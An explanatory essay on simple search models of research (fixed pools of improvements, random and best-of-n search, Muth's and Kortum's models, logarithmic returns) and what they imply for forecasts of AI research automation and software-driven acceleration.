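# Simple search models of research and what they can tell us about AI progress

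## Research as a search for improvements

A search model of research is a small mathematical model in which researchers look for ways to improve something, such as a chip, a factory process or a computer program, and only a limited number of improvements exist. People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) use such models to reason about how fast AI systems will improve, and especially how that pace will change once AI systems do part of the research. The models are deliberately crude, using a few lines of algebra or a short simulation to represent laboratories with thousands of staff.

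Suppose a team has a program that trains a small language model, an AI system that produces text. One training run takes 100 hours. Of all the edits the team could make to the code, only ten would help, each making training 10% faster. The team doesn't know which ten, so it tries edits one at a time, keeping each one that speeds up training and discarding the rest.

Those ten edits are the *pool*, the set of improvements that research can find. The pool is *fixed* if no improvements are added to it during the search. *Effort*, or x, is the total work that goes into the search. Here we measure it in weeks, but we could also use experiments or dollars. The *finding rate*, q, is the chance per unit of effort that the team finds a given improvement it has not found yet.

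Suppose q is 0.05 per week. With ten improvements still hidden, the team finds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 improvements per week on average, or one every two weeks. With five left, the average wait is four weeks, and with one left it is twenty. The first five improvements take about 13 weeks on average and the other five take another 46, although the team works just as hard and as well throughout. With all ten edits in place, the program runs about 2.59 times as fast as at the start (1.1¹⁰). This final level is called the *ceiling*, because more effort can't raise it.

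Some AI research now runs almost exactly like this. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, set an AI coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code on its own) to work on 630 lines of training code. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that cut training time. Together they made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster, so each change contributed about half a percent on average. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) treats this kind of loop, in which an agent repeatedly edits one file and keeps whatever raises a score, as the simplest of several designs. Others arrange the candidate programs in a tree or evolve populations of them.

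The agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, or one per 35 experiments. The finding rate applies to each hidden improvement separately, so it can't be calculated from these figures without knowing how many improvements there were, which nobody knows. The 20 finds would be 80% of the total if Karpathy's code held 25 improvements that the agent was able to find, but only 1% if it held 2,000.

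### Counting gains in logarithms

Two 10% speed-ups make a program 21% faster, not 20%, because the second acts on a program that is already faster (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). Ten of them make it 159% faster, while adding the percentages would give only 100%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication back into addition. The natural logarithm of 1.1 is 0.0953, so two 10% improvements add up to 0.1906, the logarithm of 1.21, and ten add up to 0.953, the logarithm of 2.59. The *gain* from an improvement is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which it raises *efficiency*, where doubling efficiency means halving the computing needed to reach a given performance. Many authors prefer to count in doublings, and a little over seven of the team's 10% improvements make one doubling.

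The yearly gains are far bigger for AI as a whole. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. A tenfold fall would equal about 24 of the team's improvements every year. These estimates are very uncertain, and different statistical assumptions can change some of them by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the progress may also come from better data rather than better algorithms.

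A better reason to use the logarithm than convenience is that it gives each edit the same value whenever the team finds it. Measured in hours, the same edit saves 9.1 hours if the team finds it first and 3.9 if the team finds it last, so the edits left in the pool shrink as the search goes on, which makes the pool awkward to reason about. The logarithm gives each edit a fixed value only if the effects of edits multiply, which fails when two edits remove the same waste.

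### What to count as output

Using the logarithm is still a choice, and it can determine what a history of research looks like. Here is the team's record in three units.

| Measure of progress | First improvement | Tenth improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved per training run | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| Rise in efficiency | 10% | 10% |
| Extra training runs from a budget of 1,000 hours | 1.0 | 2.4 |

A manager who watches hours saved will conclude that the improvements are getting smaller. One who counts how many runs the budget buys will conclude that they are getting bigger. Neither has made a mistake. (The table leaves out effort. The tenth improvement also takes ten times as long to find as the first, which is a separate matter.)

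*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines ideas as proportional improvements, so a typical idea raises incomes by a constant percentage rather than a fixed dollar amount. By that standard, research on computer chips has become much less productive. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law, but sustaining that pace has taken more and more researchers. In the 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues estimated that the number of researchers had grown more than 75-fold since the early 1970s; in a later version they give more than 18-fold.

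Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply, questions why exponential growth should be the baseline. Twenty-five doublings have made chips about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first one did. With 18 times as many researchers, each now adds about 1.8 million times as much density as a researcher did in the early 1970s. On the same facts, the productivity of chip research has fallen 18-fold if measured by growth rate, or risen more than a millionfold if measured by density added.

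*Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)* describes a small program in which a civilisation completes research projects, each made up of various tasks, and gets faster at some tasks with each project it completes. The number of completed projects typically grows exponentially or faster, and sometimes shoots up almost vertically. The share of tasks that research has sped up usually climbs in jumps along a roughly straight line from 0 to 100%, but this measure could never show an explosion because a share cannot exceed 100%.

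There is no agreed measure of the output of AI research. Some advances let a model do the same work with less computation, and others let it do work that no earlier model could do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear how to weigh the two against each other. It also notes that existing estimates of how much progress AI research effort produces use the efficiency of training models, whereas the number of AI researchers a company could deploy depends more directly on the efficiency of running them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that a model of research whose output is efficiency describes only an explosion of labour, in which the number of workers grows but their intelligence does not.

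In most of the AI literature, progress "accelerates" only if the *percentage* growth rate rises. A program that gets 10% faster every month is making steady progress in this sense, even though its speed increases by a larger amount each month.

### The questions people bring to these models

In the tiny case, returns fall because each improvement found leaves fewer to find. They can also fall because people do the easy things first. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that in fields with many unrelated problems, each doubling of total resources brings roughly the same benefit as the last.

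A company with money to spend on research wants to know how much it would gain from more researchers or faster ones. Twice as many researchers would find all the improvements in the pool in half the time if their work never overlapped, but in practice it does. AI has made the question pressing. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate the effect on research output, and concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

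Help from AI may give a one-time jump in progress or a lasting acceleration. Suppose the team's new AI agent searches quickly but can find only six of the ten edits. Progress speeds up, then returns to the human pace. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models this possibility with a robot that picks apples cheaply but cannot reach the top of the tree. The paper contrasts this with the usual models, in which AI either multiplies what human researchers do or replaces them entirely, and the faster pace persists. A quarter of fast progress after a new agent arrives is consistent with both kinds of model, so a laboratory needs to watch whether the faster pace lasts.

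The largest claims concern feedback. The team's program trains language models, and a better language model may be better at finding the next edit. If that effect outweighs the falling returns, progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues describe a software-driven intelligence explosion, a dramatic acceleration that comes from better software without better or more plentiful chips. In the simplest models, whether this could happen depends on the *returns to research* (r), the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses just three quantities: r, an initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software.

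### Between a trend line and a forecast

All of these are *stylised models*, which deliberately include only a few features of a process to show what follows from them. They sit between two more familiar ways of thinking about the future.

A trend extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take a person. Chan and colleagues note that this length at first doubled about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent pace holds, AI systems will be able to complete tasks that take a person several months by mid-2028. This extrapolation may well be a better guide to 2028 than any model of a pool of possible improvements. But it doesn't include researchers or computing, so it can't be used to work out what would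 happen if a company halved its staff or ran out of easy improvements.

A detailed forecasting model includes as many mechanisms as its builders can estimate. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research and what follows, has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses only eight, partly because a single uncertain parameter in the larger model could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The smaller model does not separately represent *research taste*, the skill of choosing which ideas or experiments to try first, so it does not forecast how fast progress would be once AI surpasses human researchers. The tiny case has just three parameters: how many improvements there are, how big they are and how easily the team finds them. It cannot produce a date, but it lets us see exactly which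 assumption produces which result.

There is no sharp line between search models and forecasts. *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated draft of a simulation of AI progress, is a search model with nearly as much detail as a forecast. It begins with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own times for design, programming, running and analysis, and its own effect on efficiency. Ten research teams pick from the pool, and as AI improves, every step gets faster except running the experiment.

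### Where the models came from

Search models of research began as a way to explain why unit costs in factories tend to fall along a regular curve as total output grows. John Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) explained the curve by random search within a fixed population of technological possibilities. Cotton-Barratt's work on research priorities in the 2010s also started from a stock of problems, but gave each one a benefit and a difficulty and asked in what order people would solve them. In related work, *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) treated the discovery of drugs and materials as a costly search in several stages that AI might improve. AI forecasters also wrote small simulations for their own use. Besides the one about research projects, there is *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, in which a simple algorithm searches an abstract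 space of possible designs. The models of 2026 combine this tradition with a separate one about feedback, which Ord traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985.

Someone who wants to build such a model today can follow much the same path, starting with the pool of improvements and a rule for how people search it and in what order they find them. The next step is to add AI agents, with their own finding rate and limits. Feedback should wait until those parts work, because it magnifies errors in them. A modest error in how fast returns fall hardly affects a forecast of next month's progress, but it can determine whether the model predicts a feedback loop that speeds up or one that dies away. The model then needs to be tested against data, first from a single well-documented problem and then from AI as a whole. Only then is it worth asking what the result shows, and the answer may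 be disappointing. The simulation of research projects worked, but the forecaster who published it said it was unclear what, if anything, anyone could learn from it.

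## Building the basic model: a fixed pool searched at random

The team with the slow training program kept every edit that helped, and the gains added up. The *accumulating* version of the model describes searches like this, where the searchers keep everything they find. In the *best-so-far* version, only the best find counts. For example, a team that needs a layout for a chip can build only one, so a hundred good layouts are worth no more to it than the best of them.

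### Keeping every find

In this example, the pool contains 100 improvements, each of which raises efficiency by 5%. Each has a finding rate q of 0.01 per unit of effort. The search is random, meaning that nobody can aim at a particular improvement and that finding one doesn't change how hard the others are to find.

Follow a single improvement. Over a small amount of effort, dx, the chance that it stays hidden is 1 − q·dx. To stay hidden through a total effort of x it has to survive every one of those small steps, so the chances multiply. As the steps get smaller the product approaches e^(−qx), where e is about 2.718. On average, then, the share of the pool that the team has found is

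1 − e^(−qx).

Cunningham and Shetty use this curve for people who search without AI. Each unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining improvements, here about 1%, so the unfound share halves every 69 units. The code assigns each improvement a random discovery point, −ln(u)/q, where u is uniform between 0 and 1, and then sorts the points.

Efficiency can reach at most 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times its starting level. After 100 units of effort, the team has found about 63 improvements and is 22 times as efficient as at the start. After 200 units it has found about 86 and is 68 times as efficient, and after 300 it has found about 95 and is 103 times as efficient. The first hundred units multiplied efficiency by 22, the second by 3.1 and the third by 1.5.

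These figures vary with luck. At 100 units, the number of finds has a standard deviation of about five, so a typical search yields between a 17-fold and a 28-fold improvement. If the same ceiling came from ten large improvements of 63% each, the average curve in logarithms would be identical, but the typical range would be 10-fold to 46-fold. Progress is therefore more erratic when the pool holds a few large improvements, even though the average curve is smooth.

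Now suppose the team puts in one unit of effort a week, and from week 100 it can search ten times as fast. It reaches a 68-fold gain in week 110 instead of week 200, and 103-fold in week 120 instead of week 300. Its lead over a team that kept the old pace peaks at about 3.5-fold around week 126, then shrinks to 1.3-fold by week 300, because the slower team is still finding improvements while the faster one has nearly run out. However fast the team searches, it can improve on its week-100 level by at most 131/22, or about sixfold, because that is all the pool has left.

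That limit depends on late finds being worth the same as early ones. Cunningham and Shetty show how to remove the limit. They wanted to reconcile their curve with a standard equation from growth economics, in which progress follows a power of cumulative research and never stops. The two are consistent if progress depends on the logarithm of 1/(share left), which equals qx and so rises in proportion to effort without limit. In the simplest case, the team's first 63 improvements would together be worth one unit of progress, as would the next 23 and the next nine. Some fields may be like that, with the deep ideas coming late. But anyone who believes in a fixed pool and fits an endless power law to a record of research is implicitly assuming that later finds are worth more in this way.

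### When some improvements are easier to find than others

Real improvements differ in how hard they are to find. A wrong setting in a configuration file may turn up in an afternoon, while a new way for a model to store information may take a decade. To represent this, we can give each improvement its own finding rate, drawn from a probability distribution. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities. It has two parameters. The shape, a, controls how strongly values cluster near zero, and the scale, θ, stretches the whole curve. The average rate is a × θ.

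The unfound share is now the average of e^(−qx) over all the rates in the pool. The gamma distribution gives a rate q a weight proportional to q^(a−1) × e^(−q/θ). Multiplying that by e^(−qx) leaves the same kind of expression, with 1/θ replaced by 1/θ + x, and adding up over all rates gives the share left:

(1 + θx)^(−a).

Once θx is well above 1, this is close to a power law, a curve in which multiplying effort by a given factor always multiplies the result by a fixed factor. With a = 1, doubling a large effort roughly halves the share left. If the rates are equal, doubling the effort instead squares the share left, so 10% becomes 1%.

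The table applies both formulas to the same 100 improvements. The average finding rate is 0.01 in each column.

| Effort | Efficiency, equal rates | Efficiency, rates spread (a = 1, θ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22-fold | 11-fold |
| 200 | 68-fold | 26-fold |
| 300 | 103-fold | 39-fold |
| 1,000 | 131-fold | 84-fold |

The team gets to 103-fold after 300 units with equal rates, but needs about 1,900 with spread rates. The ceiling is the same in both cases, but with spread rates the team approaches it so slowly that it could work for years without noticing there is one.

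The long tail arises because the team tends to find easy items first, which leaves a pool of mostly hard ones. Suppose half the pool is easy, with a rate of 0.019, and half is hard, with a rate of 0.001. After 100 units of effort, the team has found about 42 or 43 of the 50 easy items but only about five of the 50 hard ones. Hard items now make up 86% of the pool, and the average rate among unfound items has dropped from 0.01 to about 0.0036, although no item has become harder to find. Two difficulty levels are enough to produce the slowdown but not a power law, because once the easy items are gone, the number of hard items left falls exponentially. A power law needs rates spread all the way down towards zero, so that there are always harder items left after the team has found most of the easier ones.

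The spread in rates also increases the benefit of faster searching. Suppose, as before, that one team's search speeds up tenfold at week 100. With equal rates, the fast team has reached 131-fold by week 200 and the slow team 68-fold, a ratio of 1.9. With spread rates, they have reached 88-fold and 26-fold, a ratio of 3.4. The ratio is higher because much more is left in the pool, and most of it takes more searching than the slow team can do in that time.

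Language models provide a clean test of this mathematics, because a model can attempt the same problem thousands of times without learning between attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems by the Pythia models, a family of research language models. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected, but the average over all the problems followed a power law.

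They proved that the average failure rate falls as n^(−b) over n attempts if the distribution of single-attempt success rates behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, and under mild conditions only if it does. The gamma distribution behaves like q^(a−1) near zero, which is why its tail has exponent a. The late part of the curve therefore depends on the items that hardly anyone finds, and the average difficulty is a poor guide to it. If the average rate stays at 0.01 but a is 0.5, which puts more items near zero, 1,000 units of effort bring the team to 45-fold instead of 84-fold. As a becomes very large, the curve approaches the equal-rates curve. If every item has at least some minimum rate above zero, the power law eventually gives way to an exponential.

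This makes modelling difficult, because the items that matter most have no data. A thousand attempts cannot distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million. Schaeffer and colleagues got around this by fitting a distribution to the success rates and requiring it to place the right share of problems below the level they could measure. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of the usual one, which fits a line to the average. It still depends on guessing the right family of distributions. Early in a search, there may be no way to tell which distribution is right. After ten units of effort, the two columns of the table would show 1.59-fold and 1.56-fold.

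### Keeping only the best

In the best-so-far version, each attempt is a draw from a distribution of quality, and the team uses the best draw it has seen. If ten attempts each beat the original design by 5%, the team is 5% better off, compared with 63% in the accumulating version.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, considers the best of n independent draws, Z, and the chance T(z) that a single draw beats some level z. All n draws fall short of z with probability (1 − T(z))ⁿ. At the level where T(z) = m/n, this probability is (1 − m/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−m) as n grows. So n × T(Z) approaches a random number with an average of one, whatever the distribution of the draws, as long as it is continuous. Loosely, after n draws the next one has about a 1 in n chance of beating the best. Jones compares this with weather records: if the climate doesn't change, today is the hottest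 of the last n days with probability 1/n.

Setting n × T(Z) equal to one and solving for Z shows how fast the best improves. If quality is exponential, T(z) = e^(−z) and the best grows as log n. A normal distribution has a tail that falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so its best grows only as the square root of log n. A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, T(z) = z^(−c), which allows rare and enormous successes, and its best grows as n^(1/c). If quality has an upper bound, and the chance of landing within a small distance d of it is proportional to d^γ, the gap between the best and the bound shrinks as n^(−1/γ).

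| Quality of a single draw | How the best changes | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | grows as √(log n) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | grows as log n | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 |
| Pareto (c = 2) | grows as √n | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56.1 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | gap to 1 shrinks as 1/n | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

The entries are averages. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds 0.73 to the best draw in the normal case and 2.30 in the exponential case, and triples it in the Pareto case.

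The choice of unit matters here as much as it did for hours and percentages, and a claim that "returns are logarithmic" means very little unless we know what was measured. If the *gain* of a draw, measured in logarithms, is exponentially distributed, then efficiency itself follows a Pareto distribution. The best gain then grows logarithmically with the number of draws, n, while the best efficiency grows as a power of n. If the gain is normally distributed, the best efficiency grows faster than log n but more slowly than any power of n.

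A short proof shows that distributions without heavy tails can never do better than logarithmic growth. Let M be the best of n draws X₁ to Xₙ, write E for an average, and choose any positive number t. Because the exponential function curves upwards, e^(t·E[M]) is at most E[e^(tM)], a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Now e^(tM) is one of the n positive terms e^(tX₁) to e^(tXₙ), so it cannot exceed their sum, and the average of that sum is n × E[e^(tX)]. Take logarithms and divide by t:

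E[M] ≤ (log n + log E[e^(tX)]) / t.

With t fixed, only the log n term in the bound changes as the number of draws grows. For the standard normal distribution, E[e^(tX)] is e^(t²/2), and the best choice of t tightens the bound to √(2 log n). For 1,000 draws, the bound is 3.72, while the true average maximum is 3.24 if the draws are independent. The argument doesn't assume that the draws are independent, so the bound still holds if a searcher deliberately makes them unlike one another, as long as each comes from the same distribution.

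The bound limits the gain from thinking longer if that means producing more plans and choosing the best. Producing ten times as many plans improves the best one by at most a fixed amount. The bound does not apply to someone who improves a promising plan, because their later plans come from a better distribution than their earlier ones.

The proof does not cover heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto, because it requires E[e^(tX)] to be finite for some positive t, and for a Pareto distribution it is always infinite. In practice, the searcher must also be able to recognise the best draw. Suppose quality has a standard normal distribution and measurement errors are normal with the same spread. The design that looks best out of 100 then has an average true quality of 1.77, compared with 2.51 under perfect measurement.

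### Muth's explanation of the factory curve

The bounded case is the one that fits manufacturing. The factory curve is usually a power law in cumulative output, with the 200th item typically costing 80% as much as the 100th. In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, Muth complained that existing theories of this curve either failed to match the main facts or assumed what they were supposed to explain. His theory needs only random search in a fixed population of methods.

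In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) give a simple derivation of Muth's result for a process with a single component. Suppose the cost of each new method is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, a new method beats it with probability c, and when it does, it halves the cost on average. Halving the cost also halves the chance that the next try succeeds. Cost therefore falls exponentially with the number of successes, while the wait for each success grows exponentially, so cost falls as a power law in the number of tries. The average cost after t tries is exactly 1/(1 + t), so the first halving takes one try, the second takes two and the third takes four.

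Real factories improve much more slowly than this. A single component produces the 80% curve only if good methods are scarcer, so that each halving of the target cost makes a success nearly nine times less likely. McNerney and colleagues offer another explanation, in which parts of a design have to change together.

Muth also accounted for departures from a smooth power law, including a slow start and irregular progress. The formula 1/(1 + t) also starts slowly. Doubling the number of tries from one to two cuts the cost by a third, while doubling it from ten to twenty cuts the cost by 48%, close to the eventual 50%. Progress is irregular because the i-th try sets a new record with probability 1/i. On average, 1,000 tries produce only seven or eight records, and just two or three of those come after the hundredth try. During the stretches without improvement, an engineer could easily conclude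 that the process had matured.

The last is that improvement eventually stops. If only 1,000 methods exist and the factory tries them at random, it has a 63% chance of finding the best one within 1,000 tries and a 95% chance within 3,000. These percentages match the accumulating curve because finding the best method is the same problem as finding any one hidden item. The power law describes the middle of the history, after the slow start and before the factory runs out of better methods.

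To compare the model with a real factory, we have to decide what counts as a try. Most studies use cumulative output, while others use investment, research spending or time. McNerney and colleagues describe the choice as a matter of serious debate.

### Kortum's search without a ceiling

A population of techniques that runs out cannot explain a century of growth. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) lets the population improve. Applied research searches a given distribution of techniques, and basic research shifts that distribution. If the amounts of both stay constant, the long-run pace of improvement depends only on basic research. The amount of applied research determines how far practice lags behind what basic knowledge would allow.

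In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Samuel Kortum started from their model and a puzzle in American data. Over three decades, the number of industrial scientists and engineers had risen dramatically and manufacturing productivity had kept growing, but patents to domestic inventors had stayed roughly flat. Kortum explained all three trends with draws from distributions that never change. An idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product, which the i-th idea does with probability 1/i. A hundred ideas a year for one product would yield about five patents in the first year but only about a tenth of a patent in the tenth, so research has to grow at a steady rate to keep patents flat.

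Flat patenting gives steady productivity growth only if each patent is, on average, the same percentage improvement on what came before. Kortum proved that this requires a Pareto distribution. The chance that a new record is at least y times as good as the old one must not depend on how good the old one was. In the notation used above, this means T(y × z) = T(y) × T(z), which only powers of z satisfy. With c = 2, a quarter of all new records at least double the old one, whether the old one was 10 or 10,000.

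Kortum (1997), *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, the published form of the theory, departs from a fixed pool in two ways. First, it uses a Pareto distribution, which has no best technique, so researchers never exhaust it. Productivity keeps growing at the growth rate of the number of draws divided by c. If the number of draws grows by 4% a year and c is 2, productivity grows by 2% a year. Second, as Jones notes, the framework can let the distribution shift. In 1994 Kortum had left this for later work, suggesting that successful research might create general knowledge that improves every later draw. Without growth in research or a shift in the distribution, productivity has no ceiling, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

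The gain from more draws depends strongly on how heavy the tail is. Making ten times as many draws multiplies the value of the best one by 3.2 if c is 2, but by only 1.26 if c is 10. Statistical estimates of how productivity responds to past research imply a c above 10 in Kortum's model, and he acknowledged that with such values industrial research would account for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth.

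Jones doubts that steady exponential growth requires a Pareto tail. If ideas are combinations of ingredients, N ingredients make 2ᴺ recipes, and the logarithm of 2ᴺ is proportional to N. Draws that multiply that fast produce such growth even from a normal or exponential distribution. The flow of valuable ideas should be constant under Kortum's theory but rise under Jones's. Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially. Kortum's flat patent series excluded foreign inventors, and he noted that counting every patent granted in the United States would have shown a clear upward trend. Which theory the evidence supports therefore seems to depend largely on which patents one attributes to an economy's own research.

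### Choosing between the two versions

The choice between the accumulating and best-so-far versions depends mainly on whether the team can use two good finds at the same time. It usually can when the finds are edits to different parts of a program, so the accumulating version is the natural starting point for something like Karpathy's loop. According to Cunningham and Shetty, Karpathy reported that his agent's changes did add up. The team can't use two rival designs for the same part at once, or two complete plans for an experiment, so these call for the best-so-far version.

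Many problems have several slots that each hold one method at a time, and improvements in different slots combine. A training program, for example, has one slot for the rule that updates the model's weights and another for the way it reads data. Suppose the possible speed-ups in each slot are exponentially distributed with an average of 1%. A thousand draws in a single slot give a best speed-up of about 7.5%. The same thousand spread evenly over ten slots give ten speed-ups of about 5.2% each, which together make the program 66% faster. For such a problem, the number of slots matters far more than the number of draws, and a modeller who treats the whole program as one slot will badly underestimate what more searching can do. Cunningham and Shetty simplify this by treating each slot as a single apple that a searcher has either picked or not.

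In the accumulating version, spread-out finding rates are the safer default, since equal rates imply that every improvement in the pool is equally hard to find. In the best-so-far version, assuming a heavy tail needs positive evidence, because a heavy tail removes both the ceiling and the logarithmic bound. A few spectacular successes in a short record are weak evidence of a heavy tail.

When it isn't obvious whether finds add up, the team can measure the gain from each find on its own, then install all of them together and measure again. If the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, all measured in logarithms, the accumulating version fits. If it is close to the largest single gain, the finds were alternatives and only the best one counts.

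## Deciding the order in which improvements are found

So far the team has searched blindly. Real researchers have opinions about what to try next, and a model needs a rule to represent those opinions. Cotton-Barratt compares three such rules for a field in which every problem has a benefit (what a solution is worth) and a difficulty (the work it takes). People who know both would start with the problem that has the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. People who know only the difficulties would start with the easiest problem. People who know neither would work on all unsolved problems in parallel, with equal effort on each. Real fields should fall between the best-ratio rule and the parallel rule, because researchers have partial knowledge of benefits and difficulties.

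### Why returns come out roughly logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt assumes that difficulties spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many problems take 10 to 100 days as take 100 to 1,000. He also assumes that hard problems are worth no more on average than easy ones, and that no single benefit is far larger than the rest.

Suppose researchers solve the easiest problems first. Problems that take 100 to 1,000 days require ten times the total resources of those that take 10 to 100 days, because there are just as many of them and each is ten times as hard. The benefit of solving them is about the same. This gives the law of logarithmic returns, under which each tenfold increase in total resources yields roughly the same benefit as the previous tenfold increase, and each doubling yields roughly the same benefit as the previous doubling.

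Knowing the benefit of each problem as well as its difficulty changes surprisingly little. Suppose half the problems are worth ten times as much as the other half. In the middle of the field's history, researchers who choose problems by the ratio of benefit to difficulty gain the same benefit from each doubling of spending as those who choose by difficulty alone. They also stay ahead by a fixed amount, which the others could make up by spending nearly 50% more.

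Random search can give the same logarithmic law. If finding rates are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, the gamma distribution's shape parameter a is close to zero. The share of the pool found, 1 − (1 + θx)^(−a), is then approximately a × log(1 + θx).

In Cotton-Barratt's numerical example, 100 problems have equal benefits. The easiest takes one unit of resources to solve and each one after that takes 5% more than the one before, so the hardest takes about 125 units. Solving them all takes (1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1)/0.05, or about 2,610 units. (His post gives 2,484, the total for the first 99.) Because the benefits are equal, the best-ratio rule and the easiest-first rule give the same order.

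| Resources spent | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 1 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |
| 2,610 | 100 | 100 |

Under the easiest-first rule, going from 400 units of work to 800 solves 14 more problems, and going from 800 to 1,600 solves another 14. Under the parallel rule, nobody solves anything until all 100 problems have had a unit of work each. Later, returns diminish more slowly than the law predicts. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the rate of solving problems should halve, but it falls only by a factor of 1.4, because the same effort now goes into fewer unsolved problems. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this is an artefact of the model, because in most fields the number of open questions grows as work proceeds. The effect also nearly disappears with a list of 200 problems, where the rate falls by a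 factor of 1.9.

When gains grow with the logarithm of research, efficiency grows as a power of research, as it does with the best of many draws. Suppose each solution makes a program 5% more efficient. Under the easiest-first rule, efficiency after R units of research is 1 + 0.05R. Once the search is well under way, doubling the research therefore roughly doubles the efficiency, so the returns to research, r, are about 1. If each solution adds 10% instead, r is nearly 2. Cotton-Barratt uses the same step to explain the factory curve.

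The philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred the law in 1978 from the history of science, where first-rate discoveries seemed to arrive at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt adds that new drugs have been approved at a steady rate in the United States despite exponentially rising spending, though he notes that this may have other causes.

The law fails early in a field, when returns are better than logarithmic. In the example, the first five units solve four problems and the next five solve another four. It fails at the end too, when every problem has been solved and a further 2,610 units would achieve nothing. The law also fails if one discovery is worth more than all the others together, because progress then depends on when that discovery comes. A link between difficulty and benefit would matter just as much. If benefit rises with the square root of difficulty,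 total benefit grows roughly as the square root of resources, which is much faster than a logarithm.

### Taste as a choice among candidates

A simulation can reduce research taste, which is hard to define, to a single number. *Pseudocode for the model* comes from the work behind AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which estimated how quickly AI would advance after it began to automate AI research. In the model, each research team has a taste, T. When the team is ready to start an experiment, it looks at T candidates drawn at random from the pool of 10,000 and runs the best one, so a team with T = 1 chooses at random.

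To see what T is worth, suppose that the value of an experiment follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The best of T candidates then averages

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T.

To see why, suppose T light bulbs are switched on together, and their lifetimes are independent draws from an exponential distribution with a mean of one year. The first failure comes after 1/T years on average. With exponential lifetimes, a bulb that has been on for a while is just as likely to fail in the next day as a new one, so the next failure takes another 1/(T − 1) years on average. The last bulb takes a further year on average after the second-to-last fails. Adding up the waits gives the average lifetime of the longest-lasting bulb, which is the best of the T draws.

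With T = 10 the sum is 2.93, so a team that can compare ten candidates gets about 2.9 times as much from each experiment as a team that chooses blindly. Comparing 20 raises this only to 3.6. The simulation instead draws durations and effects from lognormal distributions, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. There the benefit depends on how much the candidates differ. The best of ten is worth 3.4 times the average candidate if the logarithm of value has a standard deviation of 1, and 6.7 times if the standard deviation is 2.

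Anyone who copies this design should change how it ranks experiments. The rule divides an experiment's effect on efficiency by the staff time it needs, and ignores how long it runs on the computers. The draft acknowledges this shortcut, which makes the ranking less accurate as AI speeds up the staff work but not the runs. The draft also expresses the effect as a multiplier, so the rule, taken literally, ranks an experiment that takes one week of staff time and has a multiplier of 1.00, meaning no effect, above one that takes 1.2 weeks and has a multiplier of 1.10. Dividing the logarithm of the multiplier by the staff time avoids this second problem.

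### What selection does to a fixed pool

Now let a team work through an entire pool. Every experiment takes equally long and the values again follow an exponential distribution. For a large pool, the share of the total value that the team has collected looks like this:

| Share of experiments run | Blind choice (T = 1) | T = 10 | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 33% |
| 25% | 25% | 55% | 60% |
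| 50% | 50% | 84% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

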